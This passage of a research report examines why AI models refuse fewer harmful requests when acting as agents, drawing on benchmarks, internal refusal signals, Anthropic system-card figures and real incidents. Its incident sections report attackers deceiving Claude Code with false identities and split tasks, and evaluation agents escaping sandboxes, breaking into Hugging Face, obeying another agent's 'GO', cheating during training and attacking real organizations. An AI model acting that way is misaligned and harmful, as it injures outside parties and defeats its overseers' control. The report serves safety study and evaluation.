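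Neither experiment shows that training on agent tasks is more damaging than other training. Hahm and colleagues cite earlier work in which further training on mathematics or medicine also made models more harmful. Comparing agent training with an equal amount of harmless non-agent training would show how much of the loss of caution comes from learning to act as an agent.

### Writing code and explaining a topic

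A user can ask a model to explain a keylogger, which is a program that records what someone types, or to write one. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, report that thirteen models specialized for coding refused nearly all harmful requests for explanations but fewer of the matching requests for programs. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. The paper reviews other researchers' test sets, but these figures come from Young and Moody's own unpublished benchmark, so readers cannot check the prompts or the scoring.

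If models refuse requests for programs less often than requests for knowledge, a developer tool could have a lower refusal rate than a chatbot because people ask it for more programs, even if the model behaved identically in both. The mix of requests also affects benchmarks. In *Code as a Weapon* (2026), Young and Moody sorted 6,675 harmful prompts from eight collections and found 4,748 requests for programs and 1,923 for knowledge. Some collections consist almost entirely of program requests and others mix the two, so their refusal rates are not comparable.

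The sorting of prompts into categories seems reliable. Five AI judges voted on each prompt, and their majority label matched the label from an earlier, almost entirely different panel on 94% of the 3,133 prompts both panels labeled. This agreement shows that the categories are clear, but not that models respond to them differently.

The distinction cannot explain the agent's effect in JAWS-Bench, where the user asked for malicious code both with and without the agent. It also cannot explain much of the drop seen in agents that browse the web or make payments, since their users were not asking for programs.

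### Purpose hidden in technical detail

A security request can list several legitimate operations without mentioning what they achieve together. Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail*, built a dataset of about 2,200 such requests. They divided cybersecurity into areas and subareas, then generated requests in each that left out the harmful intent. They used several language models to check that every request would still provide a harmful capability and that its purpose was unstated. They then tested nine agents in OpenHands, the same open-source scaffold that Saha and colleagues used.

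Safety varied widely between areas of cybersecurity, so testing only a few could give a misleading average. Checking each step of the agent's work caught significantly more harmful cases than relying on the model to refuse the initial request, though it still missed a non-trivial share. The harm was evidently easier to recognize once the agent's actions were visible.

Xu and colleagues recovered a meaningful part of that improvement without running anything, by having the models first work through their likely actions and the consequences. This step gave the models no new facts about the user or the target. They must therefore have been able to infer some of the harm from the request, but did not do so when they went straight to the task.

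The agents in JAWS-Bench also produced harmful code more often when requests left out their malicious purpose. *CIBER* (2026), a benchmark for agents that run code, found that the agents strongly resisted explicit threats but systematically failed on implicit ones.

This explanation for the drop in refusals between chat and agents has two problems. First, a request with no stated purpose is just as obscure in chat, so researchers would need to show that the same model misses more of the harm when it works as an agent. Second, it is harder to justify labeling a request "harmful" when its purpose is missing, since an honest tester might send some of the same requests.

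### Work over many steps

The four models Kumar and Maple tested almost always refused direct requests in a code editor, but they refused less consistently when the same aims were spread over a longer project. This contrast fits both the many-steps explanation and the hidden-purpose one, because a long project can bury the original aim under later work and can also make each request look more ordinary.

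Takehi and colleagues tested the effect of accumulating steps more directly, using harmful questions about pictures. They took questions that a model had refused without tools, gave it access to tools, and counted its calls. The model still refused almost all of the questions when it called no tool, but it refused steadily fewer with one, two, and three or more calls.

This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models chose how many tool calls to make. A model that has decided to refuse has no reason to keep examining the picture, while one that has decided to answer may continue. The number of calls could therefore be a result of the decision to comply as well as a cause.

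In a second test, Takehi and colleagues repeated the original question and picture just before the final answer. This reduced failures in every model they tested, by 7.6% on average. If that is a relative reduction, this step reversed about half of the average increase in failures that the tools had caused. The repetition may have helped because the model had lost track of the request, or because it gave the model a second chance to consider it.

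The information the tools returned made little difference. When the researchers replaced a working zoom tool with one that always returned the original picture, the failure rate barely changed (34.2% against 34.0%). Using the tools did change how the models began their responses. Even among successful refusals, the share that opened by describing the picture, before addressing whether to help, rose from about 19% to 52%.

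### Refusal signals inside the model

With open-weight models, researchers can also examine the internal calculations that precede a refusal. A model represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers average the activations for harmful requests and subtract the average for harmless ones. The difference is often called the refusal direction, because adding or removing it can change how often a model refuses. The dot product *h · r* measures how strongly a new request's activations, *h*, align with the refusal direction scaled to length one, *r*.

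A useful signal should be stronger for harmful requests. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the signal separates the two groups perfectly.

In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 400 harmful requests for tool use and changed each as little as possible to make a harmless version. Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of the harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% as an agent. The team then added the parts of an agent's prompt one at a time and measured how well the refusal signal from chat still worked.

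| Separation of harmful from harmless requests (AUROC) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Chat, lengthened to match the full agent prompt | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |
| Agent role and tool-use instructions, but no tool descriptions | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| Full agent prompt with tool descriptions | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Full prompt, with nonsense words in the tool descriptions | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |
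| Full prompt, with tool descriptions in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |

The tool descriptions caused the largest drop in the signal in all three models, and a longer prompt alone caused a much smaller drop. The format of the descriptions mattered more than their meaning. Developers normally describe tools in a structured format that software can read. The signal stayed weak when the researchers kept this format but replaced the words with nonsense, and it largely recovered when they put the original information into plain text.

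To test whether the format also affected behaviour, Pan and colleagues calculated the average change it made to Llama's activations and subtracted that change as the model replied. Refusals rose from 5% to 47.5% and harmful actions fell from 95% to 45%, so the format explains part of the failure. Doubling the correction made more than three quarters of the replies unusable, so simply strengthening it did not restore the remaining refusals.

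The effect may be weaker in commercial models. In another test, the team had each model judge the request before the agent started work. Changing the tool descriptions from the structured format to plain text raised Llama's refusals from 6% to 72%. Gemini 3.1 Flash's refusals rose only from 70.5% to 79.5%, and GPT-5.4 mini's fell from 66.4% to 57.4%.

Rodríguez and colleagues found that models with tools still detect much of the harm. In the eight open-weight models they tested, the chat signal separated harmful from harmless tool requests with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.91. The signal strength at which the models refused changed more. With tools, the models refused the third of harmful requests with the weakest signals 43 to 98 percentage points less often than in chat. The difference was generally smaller for the requests with the strongest signals.

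The same team found that partly different neurons, the small processing units inside the model, carried the harm signal in chat and with tools. In each setting, the signal weakened more when the team disabled the neurons that contributed most in that setting than when it disabled those that contributed most in the other. This pattern held in seven models but was not clear in gpt-oss-20b, which has a different architecture.

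Gupta and colleagues tested whether a weaker signal was enough to explain the harmful actions. The signal was weaker with tools in four of their five models, and a weaker signal predicted a forbidden action in all five. But restoring the signal to its level in chat prevented only 13% to 34% of the forbidden actions in four models. It prevented 90% in the fifth, Gemma 3 27B, which had taken few such actions before the change. In most cases where restoring the signal worked, the model stopped using the tool. When it still used one, at least 80% of its actions were still forbidden.

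Restoring the signal may have had a limited effect because, as Rodríguez and colleagues found, models with tools also need a stronger signal before they refuse. But the measured direction may be an imperfect guide to refusal. When Gupta and colleagues removed that direction from Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 27B in chat, the models refused more, whereas removing a pure refusal signal should make them refuse less.

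### Telling the explanations apart

In the experiment by Rodríguez and colleagues, refusals fell at the model's first decision, before a long sequence of work could distract it. Signals inside the models also show that they had not simply failed to recognize the harm. Since neither explanation fully accounts for the drop, something about the presence of tools must lower refusals even when the purpose is clear and the task has barely begun.

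The evidence does not yet show whether the cause is missing safety examples or later training for agent tasks. Pan and colleagues suggest that tool training teaches models to associate structured tool descriptions with taking action. But the same result could arise if safety training rarely included such descriptions. Rodríguez and colleagues say that their experiments cannot identify which stage of training is responsible.

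To find out why a model refuses less often with tools than in chat, a developer could save copies of it throughout training and give each copy the same harmful requests in both settings. A gap in refusals before tool training would suggest that safety training did not carry over to tool use, while a gap that appeared or widened afterwards would suggest that tool training eroded the model's caution, though both could happen in the same model.

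The effects of a hidden purpose and a long task are also hard to separate, because real projects often combine the two. An experiment would need four versions of each security request, with the purpose stated or omitted and the work done in one step or many. If omitting the purpose reduced refusals equally in short and long tasks, the main problem would be recognizing the purpose. If models refused less often over many steps even when the user had stated the purpose at the start, the cause would be the length of the work.

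For security requests, the wording may matter more than the agent, as it seemed to in JAWS-Bench. But the models in that test are old, and the studies of internal signals used open-weight models of at most 70 billion parameters. A current commercial model that reasons at length before acting might detect more of the harm or refuse at a different threshold.

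## How do current commercial models behave in a terminal agent?

Developers test each model before release and publish many of the results in a report called a system card. Anthropic's system cards include a test of malicious requests inside Claude Code, its terminal agent. In the results from autumn 2026, Anthropic's current models refused between 81% and 91% of these requests, and the models with published figures helped with nearly all permitted requests. Those rates alone do not show whether the terminal weakened the models' refusals, because the chat tests in the same cards use different requests.

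### The Claude Code test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the test as it stood in September. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is the public version, while Mythos has looser safeguards for security and biology work and is available only to vetted customers.

The test has 61 malicious requests and 61 permitted ones. The malicious requests break Anthropic's usage policy, for example by asking for malware, code for flooding a website with traffic, or software that monitors someone without their consent. The permitted requests involve sensitive work, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities, analysing the output of a penetration test, or running network reconnaissance tools. A scan for open services would therefore probably be permitted.

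Anthropic gives each model the standard Claude Code tools and system prompt and makes every request ten times, for a total of 1,220 runs. It leaves out the additional safeguards it may apply in production, so the test measures only the models' trained refusals.

The same card reports a second test, in which the model operates a computer through its screen and command line. The test's 112 harmful tasks cover surveillance and unauthorized data collection, harmful content, and large-scale abuse.

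| September 2026 results | Malicious coding requests refused | Permitted coding requests helped with | Harmful computer-use tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% | 85.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% | 85.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% | 84.7% |
| Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% | 93.8% |

Mythos 5.1 failed to refuse in about 59 of its 610 malicious runs, and Opus 5 in about 100. The published rates measure compliance at most, not how often the resulting programs worked. In JAWS-Bench, the share of working programs was far below the share of accepted requests.

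Opus 5 accepted 1.3 percentage points more of the permitted requests than Mythos 5.1 did, and 6.7 points more of the malicious ones. The practical effect depends on how common each kind of request is. If permitted requests outnumbered malicious ones by 100 to 1, Opus 5 would help with about 20 more permitted requests for each extra malicious request it accepted. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage the malicious request could do, which neither percentage measures.

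The card gives examples of the requests but not the full set, so outside readers cannot tell how explicit the malicious ones are about their purpose. This could matter a great deal, because the agents in JAWS-Bench produced harmful code far more often when the malicious purpose was missing from the request. A set of mostly explicit requests for malware would therefore make a model look stricter than a set where the purpose was usually unstated.

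An average refusal rate of 90% also doesn't show how easily a user could succeed by trying again. If a model always accepted the same 10% of requests and always refused the rest, repeating a refused request would achieve nothing. But if every request had an independent 10% chance of success on each attempt, a user who tried ten times would have about a 65% chance of getting help at least once. Both patterns produce the same average. Anthropic already has the ten results for each request, so it could show which pattern is closer to the truth by publishing how many requests each model accepted at least once.

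The refusal rate also does not measure what a member of the public would get from Fable 5.1, because the finished product adds classifiers. Vetted Mythos customers have looser classifiers for their field, so the safeguards on their use probably depend more on trained refusal.

### Opus 5 in three tests

Of the four models, Opus 5 refused the smallest share of malicious requests in Claude Code but the largest share of harmful computer-use tasks, so neither result alone is enough to call it the least or most cautious.

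In the computer-use comparison, the rate for Opus and Sonnet models is an average of runs with and without extended reasoning, while the Mythos models always reason before they act. Some of the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 could come from this difference.

A third source of evidence, an automated audit by Anthropic, also favours Opus 5. In the audit, Mythos 5.1 cooperated with human misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5 and was somewhat more willing to accept claims of authorization that it could not verify. The second weakness matters particularly in security work, and a refusal test that contains few such claims could miss it.

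All the fully trained models refused to take part in two simulated influence campaigns, one meant to suppress votes for a candidate and the other to inflame social divisions. Anthropic says both clearly violate its usage policy. Current Claude models can therefore refuse long tasks they have tools for when the purpose is obvious enough, but two scenarios are too few to show how reliably they do so.

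### A year of changing tests

Anthropic has published this kind of test since at least 2025, when its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 listed "Agentic coding" and "Malicious use of Claude Code" as separate evaluations (Anthropic, 2025). It has changed the test since then, so it is hard to trace a trend across system cards.

*Claude Code*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports figures from spring 2026. Mythos Preview refused 96.7% of malicious requests and helped with 92.8% of permitted ones, while the older Sonnet 4.6 refused 80.9% and helped with 97.5%. Only Sonnet 4.6 ran with a reminder that accompanies file reading, so the 16-point gap in refusal rates does not isolate the effect of either the model or the reminder.

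Several later cards compare models in words rather than numbers. Anthropic places Mythos 5 between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on its coding and computer-use safety tests. It also reports that Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but refuses permitted requests more often.

The most useful recent figures come from Anthropic's (2026) October summary of the Claude Haiku 5.5 system card on its Transparency Hub. The test again used 61 malicious and 61 permitted requests, each run ten times, and the computer-use test again had 112 tasks.

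| October 2026 results | Malicious coding requests refused | Harmful computer-use tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 88.5% | 87.5% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 85.2% | 79.5% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 84.3% | 82.6% |
| Opus 5.5 | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 66.6% | 58.9% |

Mythos 5.1 has different scores in the two tables. Its refusal rate in Claude Code fell from 90.3% in September to 88.5% in October, while its computer-use rate rose from 85.7% to 87.5%. Anthropic warned in the September card that scores for earlier models vary between cards because it updates its evaluations. An update or a fresh set of runs could explain a change of this size, so a two-point difference between cards is weak evidence that one model is more careful than another.

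Opus 5 refused 83.6% of malicious requests in September, and its successor, Opus 5.5, refused 81.0% in October. This drop of 2.6 points is only slightly larger than the change for Mythos 5.1, which was the same model both times, so it may not reflect a real difference between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. In the computer-use test, however, the refusal rate fell from 93.8% for Opus 5 to 79.5% for Opus 5.5. Mythos 5.1's score rose slightly over the same period, so a harder edition of the test is unlikely to explain the fall, and Opus 5.5 probably does refuse fewer of these tasks.

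Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 also reports that, among the models it evaluated as agents, Opus 5.5 helped most often with dual-use and benign security tasks and refused malicious ones least often. Opus 5 showed the same pattern in Claude Code. Sonnet 5, by contrast, refused more than Sonnet 4.6 did, both for malicious requests and for dual-use and benign ones. All of these differences seem to largely reflect how willing each model is to help with security tasks of any kind.

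Haiku 4.5 refused 66.6% of malicious requests and helped with 88.7% of permitted ones, while Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% and helped with 98.9%. Haiku 5.5 must be better at telling the two kinds apart, because a model that only refused more often would have helped with fewer permitted requests. This is the cleanest comparison between generations because Anthropic reported both models together. It shows that a developer can make a small model both stricter and more useful in a terminal.

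Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, announced on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the October table describes the previous generation.

### Which differences are larger than chance?

Anthropic reports margins of error for many of its chat results but not for its Claude Code results. Readers can estimate the missing margins, but their size depends on what the reader wants to know.

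The usual 95% margin for a percentage is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the observed rate and *n* is the number of independent observations. With a refusal rate of 90% and 610 independent runs, the margin is about 2.4 percentage points. But ten runs of each of 61 requests are not 610 independent observations. If a model always gives the same answer to a given request, the repeats add no information about other requests, so *n* is only 61 and the margin is about 7.5 points.

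Real models probably fall between these extremes. The correlation between repeated runs, *ρ*, is 0 if the runs are independent and 1 if they always agree. With ten runs per request, the variance is 1 + 9*ρ* times the variance for independent runs. A correlation of 0.5 would give a margin of about 5.6 points.

The smaller margin, at most about 2.4 points, is still the right one for describing how a model behaves on these exact 61 requests, because the only uncertainty then comes from the model's varying answers. Anyone estimating how the model treats malicious coding requests in general also has to allow for the possibility that a different 61 would have given a different result.

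| Difference in malicious requests refused | Gap in points | Margin for these 61 requests, at most | Margin for requests in general, if all ten runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 over Mythos 5.1 (September) | 0.4 | ±3.3 | ±10.4 |
| Mythos 5.1 over Opus 5 (September) | 6.7 | ±3.8 | ±11.9 |
| Mythos 5.1 over Opus 5.5 (October) | 7.5 | ±4.0 | ±12.7 |
| Haiku 5.5 over Haiku 4.5 (October) | 17.7 | ±4.7 | ±14.9 |

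The gap between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 is far too small to distinguish from chance. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 refused fewer of these requests than Mythos 5.1, but they might not refuse fewer in another set. For requests in general, the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 would be larger than chance only if the correlation between repeated runs was below about 0.24. The improvement from Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5 is larger than chance even under the most pessimistic assumption about that correlation.

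Both models in each row received the same requests, but these margins are calculated as if they had received separate sets. If both models struggle with the same requests, the true margins are smaller, though only results for individual requests would show by how much. Comparing the models request by request might still not settle the comparison between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. If each model always gave the same answer to the same request, their 6.7-point gap would amount to four requests out of 61. Four differences all in the same direction would arise by chance about one time in eight.

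The computer-use test has similar limits. A rate of 85.7% is 96 tasks out of 112, with a margin of error of about 6.5 points. Opus 5 led Mythos 5.1 by nine tasks in September, which is close to the largest gap chance could plausibly produce, even before accounting for the difference in reasoning. The 14.3-point fall from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is more convincing because its margin of error is about 8.7 points.

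The models mostly differ little in how often they help with permitted requests. The four in the September card helped between 96.9% and 99.7% of the time, so this half of the test has little room left to show improvement. Including more requests near the edge of what Anthropic permits might separate the models better.

### Chat results from the same system cards

In the September card, Mythos 5.1 gave a harmless response to 99.67% of 300 harmful election requests sent as single messages without a system prompt. It refused 90.3% of malicious requests in Claude Code. The terminal may not explain all of this roughly nine-point difference, because the tests also used different kinds of requests and one counted harmless responses while the other counted refusals.

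But the requests concern different subjects. An election request might ask for false information about how to vote, while a Claude Code request might ask for malware. The subject can make a noticeable difference even in the same setting. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.3% of risky single messages about suicide and self-harm but 95.7% of those about disordered eating.

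The scoring also differs. In Claude Code, Anthropic counts whether the model refused, but a reply to someone in distress can be "harmless" without being a refusal. Often it should not be a refusal, since the best reply may offer support and direct the person to human help.

There is also no single chat rate to use as a baseline. In longer conversations about self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately only 60% of the time without a system prompt, but 94% of the time on Anthropic's chat site, which adds a standard one. The terminal agent would appear much safer than chat if the baseline were the 60% figure, and less safe if it were the single-message figure. The rise from 60% to 94% also shows that a system prompt can make a model considerably more careful, so a terminal agent's system prompt does not necessarily weaken safety.

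Two tests that both concern security still cannot show how the terminal affects refusals if their requests differ. Opus 5.5 refused every exploit request in *CyberDualEval* but only 81% of malicious requests in Claude Code, and a request for an exploit is not the same as a request for monitoring software. The published rates are therefore consistent with a large drop in the terminal, no drop, or greater caution there. If Opus 5.5 refused 95% of the 61 Claude Code requests in chat, the terminal would account for a 14-point drop. If it also refused 81% in chat, the terminal would make no difference.

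Anthropic could settle this fairly easily for its own models by sending the same 61 requests to each model without tools or the Claude Code system prompt. It could then add the system prompt and the tools separately, as Rodríguez and colleagues did with their smaller models. It would need to do the same with the 61 permitted requests.

### Models from other developers

All of these refusal rates come from Claude models running in Anthropic's own agent, so they are a poor basis for estimating how a model from OpenAI or Google behaves in a terminal. Companies use different scaffolds and train their models to follow different rules. Another company might permit a request that breaks Anthropic's usage policy, so a lower refusal rate for its model could partly reflect that difference in rules.

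Models from different companies vary in other tests of agent safety. On a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, Anthropic reports that attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases. The figure was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% for most of the rest. Fable 5.1 had its blocking classifiers switched on, and the other companies' public services may not have had comparable protection. Because the benchmark measures attacks on users, its results don't show how often these models would help a user who intends misuse.

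OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was as strict as Opus 5.5 in *CyberDualEval* but refused nothing in Sun and Zhang's robot tests, so a model that is strict on one set of requests may not be strict on another.

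## What do incidents outside controlled tests show?

People have used coding agents to break into real organizations, and models in security exercises have attacked real systems unrelated to the exercise. These incidents show that a model's safety training can fail when real systems are at risk, but they can't show that the developer setting caused the failure, because nobody gave the same model the same requests in a chat window.

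When a person misuses an agent, the model's failure is that it didn't refuse. In a security exercise, nobody intends harm and the model has permission to attack a practice system, so the failure is that it exceeds that permission. In both kinds of incident, the reason the model took part can differ from the reason no other safeguard stopped it.

### Espionage and extortion with Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

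The operators chose the targets and connected Claude Code to security-testing tools, most of them open source. Claude then looked for weaknesses, broke into systems, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to attack and deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. Claude also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

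The operators got Claude to take part by posing as employees of legitimate security firms and dividing the campaign into tasks that each looked routine. Anthropic calls the false identity the key to gaining Claude's cooperation. However, it does not identify any request that Claude declined, so readers cannot tell whether Claude refused at first or how many attempts the deception took.

Claude therefore probably cooperated because the operators lied about the purpose of the work, which they could also have done in a chat window. The agent's main contribution was the ability to carry out the work. With only a chatbot, the group would have needed many more people to attack 30 organizations. An agent can make a campaign of this size practical even if it refuses as often as a chatbot does.

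Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity, and over the next ten days it banned accounts and notified the affected organizations. Account monitoring limited the campaign, but some of the intrusions had already succeeded.

Anthropic had found an earlier case in June 2025 and published it that August. A criminal used Claude for data theft and extortion by giving it general goals and leaving it to work out the details, which Anthropic calls "vibe hacking". The attacker already had access to the victims' networks, and people still closely directed the operation. Anthropic presents the espionage campaign as an escalation because it needed much less human direction. This suggests that agents became more capable, or that attackers learned to use them better, within a few months. The comparison doesn't show whether Claude had become more willing to help.

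### The September 2026 cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of the groups used Claude for attacks on computer systems:

| Anthropic's label | Who was involved | Reported scale | What they used Claude for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Operators linked to Russian state espionage | More than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and Europe | Deceptive emails, maintaining malware, sorting stolen data |
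| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group | Several companies, including one whose breach exposed about 200 of its customers | Finding exposed credentials, intrusions, bulk data theft |
| GTG-10007 | A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organizations | Finding unknown software flaws, scouting government networks, intrusions |
| GTG-50020 | A Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies in roughly four days, after earlier attacks on other industries | Testing and attacking web applications |
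| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking political activist | 42 targets, with internal access to at least 14 | Intrusions and a search site for stolen personal data |

There were fewer victims than targets. GTG-50020, for example, tried to access an unreleased Claude model and failed every time.

Anthropic attributes the scale of these operations mainly to the models' capability, since work that once needed a skilled team now needs one or two people and an agent. The cases of the activist and the undergraduates support that view, as does the fact that the attacks mostly relied on familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords and outdated software. But the models may also have become easier to persuade. The case studies would look much the same either way, because they include almost no detail about how the attackers presented their requests and identify no cyber request that Claude declined.

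Another part of the same report does describe a refusal. The operator of a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants, to provoke the security forces into acting against them. Claude refused, and the operator continued with claims from anonymous sources instead. The refusal blocked the most dangerous request but did not end the operation, which would not be clear from a simple count of refusals.

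Claude's role also varied widely. Some attackers used it conversationally to help build malware or deceptive websites. Others let groups of agents work for hours or days with little supervision. Anthropic notes that several of the most serious breaches came from operations that a person directed at every step. An attacker who asks for help one piece at a time can evidently do as much damage as one who hands over the whole task, but has to spend more time on it.

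Missing safeguards played a part in some cases. Several groups used stolen API keys, codes that let a program use a paid service on a customer's account. GTG-50029 operated for a month using only stolen keys, so its requests appeared to come from legitimate customers. This failure of account security would have been a problem however often Claude refused.

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, and it says their safeguards greatly reduce their ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. The finding is limited evidence that the safeguards work, because Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so attackers could have used it for at most three of the nine months, and only vetted customers can use Mythos. Anthropic can also count only the activity it detects.

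### What the published cases leave out

All of these cases involve Claude, and Anthropic chose which ones to publish. It describes the cases in its September report as its most notable and novel, and says they are not typical misuse. A separate analysis drew on a larger group of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but this group also includes only people whom Anthropic caught.

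Published cases are especially likely to leave out refusals. If Claude refuses an attacker's first request and the attacker gives up, there is no operation to investigate. These cases are therefore the ones in which Claude helped enough to make the result worth reporting, so they don't show whether it refused 50% of malicious requests or 99%.

Attackers also have reason to choose a coding agent over a chatbot even if it refuses just as often, because it can run commands and process stolen files. Claude Code's prominence in these reports is therefore not evidence that it refuses less. To test whether it does, Anthropic could count how many people behind the 832 accounts tried the same task in both chat and an agent, and how often the model refused in each. The comparison would be imperfect, because people who move to an agent after a refusal in chat may also reword their requests, but it would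 be far more informative than more case studies.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The second kind of incident began with capture-the-flag-style exercises, in which a participant breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden data. AI developers use these exercises to measure what a model could do for an attacker, and they usually switch off some safeguards that could hide the model's abilities.

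In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a very difficult set of such tasks. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead, they exploited unknown flaws in OpenAI's own systems, reached the internet, shared their discoveries on an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were mostly looking for answers to their tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model. Agents running the public model GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private data into a public dataset.

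OpenAI's security monitoring detected unusual activity on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion. One of OpenAI's teams had seen early signs in late May, but the managers who handled a related outage in July did not know what those signs meant.

Capability was clearly necessary, since a weaker model could not have found the flaws. The tasks also encouraged extreme measures. The 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that cheating had increased during the training of a model that contributed to the one responsible, and that the training had then rewarded the cheating.

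Some agents saw what the others were doing, called it unethical and declined to join. One agent stopped because the attack on Hugging Face seemed unauthorized, then continued after another agent posted "GO". It had accepted permission from an agent that had no authority to give it. Anthropic's audit found a milder form of this weakness in Mythos 5.1.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. Using public ChatGPT's scaffold and system prompt could reduce that tendency more than a hundredfold. This is the most direct evidence from these incidents that the software around a model affects what it does.

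OpenAI changed the scaffold and the system prompt together, so the result does not separate their effects. The result also omits the two underlying rates, so readers cannot tell how many attacks the change would prevent. Because the comparison used ChatGPT's scaffold, it does not show how the model would behave in Codex.

### Anthropic's review of its own exercises

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for similar events. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that in six runs, Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. The prompts incorrectly described the environment as a simulation without internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that supplied the exercises.

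The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, and continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems installed it. The model had considered that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.
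- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, later concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. It changed its view on September 9, after a longer investigation. Anthropic now says the models showed biased reasoning, in which they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. It also says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. The correction took six weeks and required new experiments, which is a reason for caution about any developer's first account of an incident, including accounts of misuse.

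In those experiments, Anthropic restarted the models partway through the original runs and changed the evidence in front of them. Opus 4.7 had assumed that the real company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company's systems and the fictional target had the same name. It proceeded much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorized, so missing context explains much of its behaviour. Similar clues that the environment was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

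When Anthropic reran the research model from earlier points, it continued the attack in most runs, so its original decision to stop was less reassuring than it had seemed in July. A single outcome, good or bad, is little evidence of what a model usually does.

The missing safeguards explain why these attempts got as far as they did. Anthropic found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents. But the lack of classifiers cannot explain why the models attempted the attacks. In a simulated version of the software-package incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. A difference that large under the same conditions must come mostly from the models.

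### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in the last week of July. It ran a security exercise 122 times with seven models, deliberately allowing internet access and turning off the developers' cyber classifiers. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

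In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created false identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. On July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

AISI had given these agents internet access, so they did not break out of anything, unlike OpenAI's agents. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt made the task appear to have no legitimate solution. But some agents interfered with outsiders even when they had the instructions they needed, so the mistake only partly explains the behavior.

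Total run counts are available for the AISI and Anthropic incidents, but not for the misuse cases, and the resulting rates are very different. Anthropic's July review found unauthorized access in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs in AISI's exercise, or about one in five.

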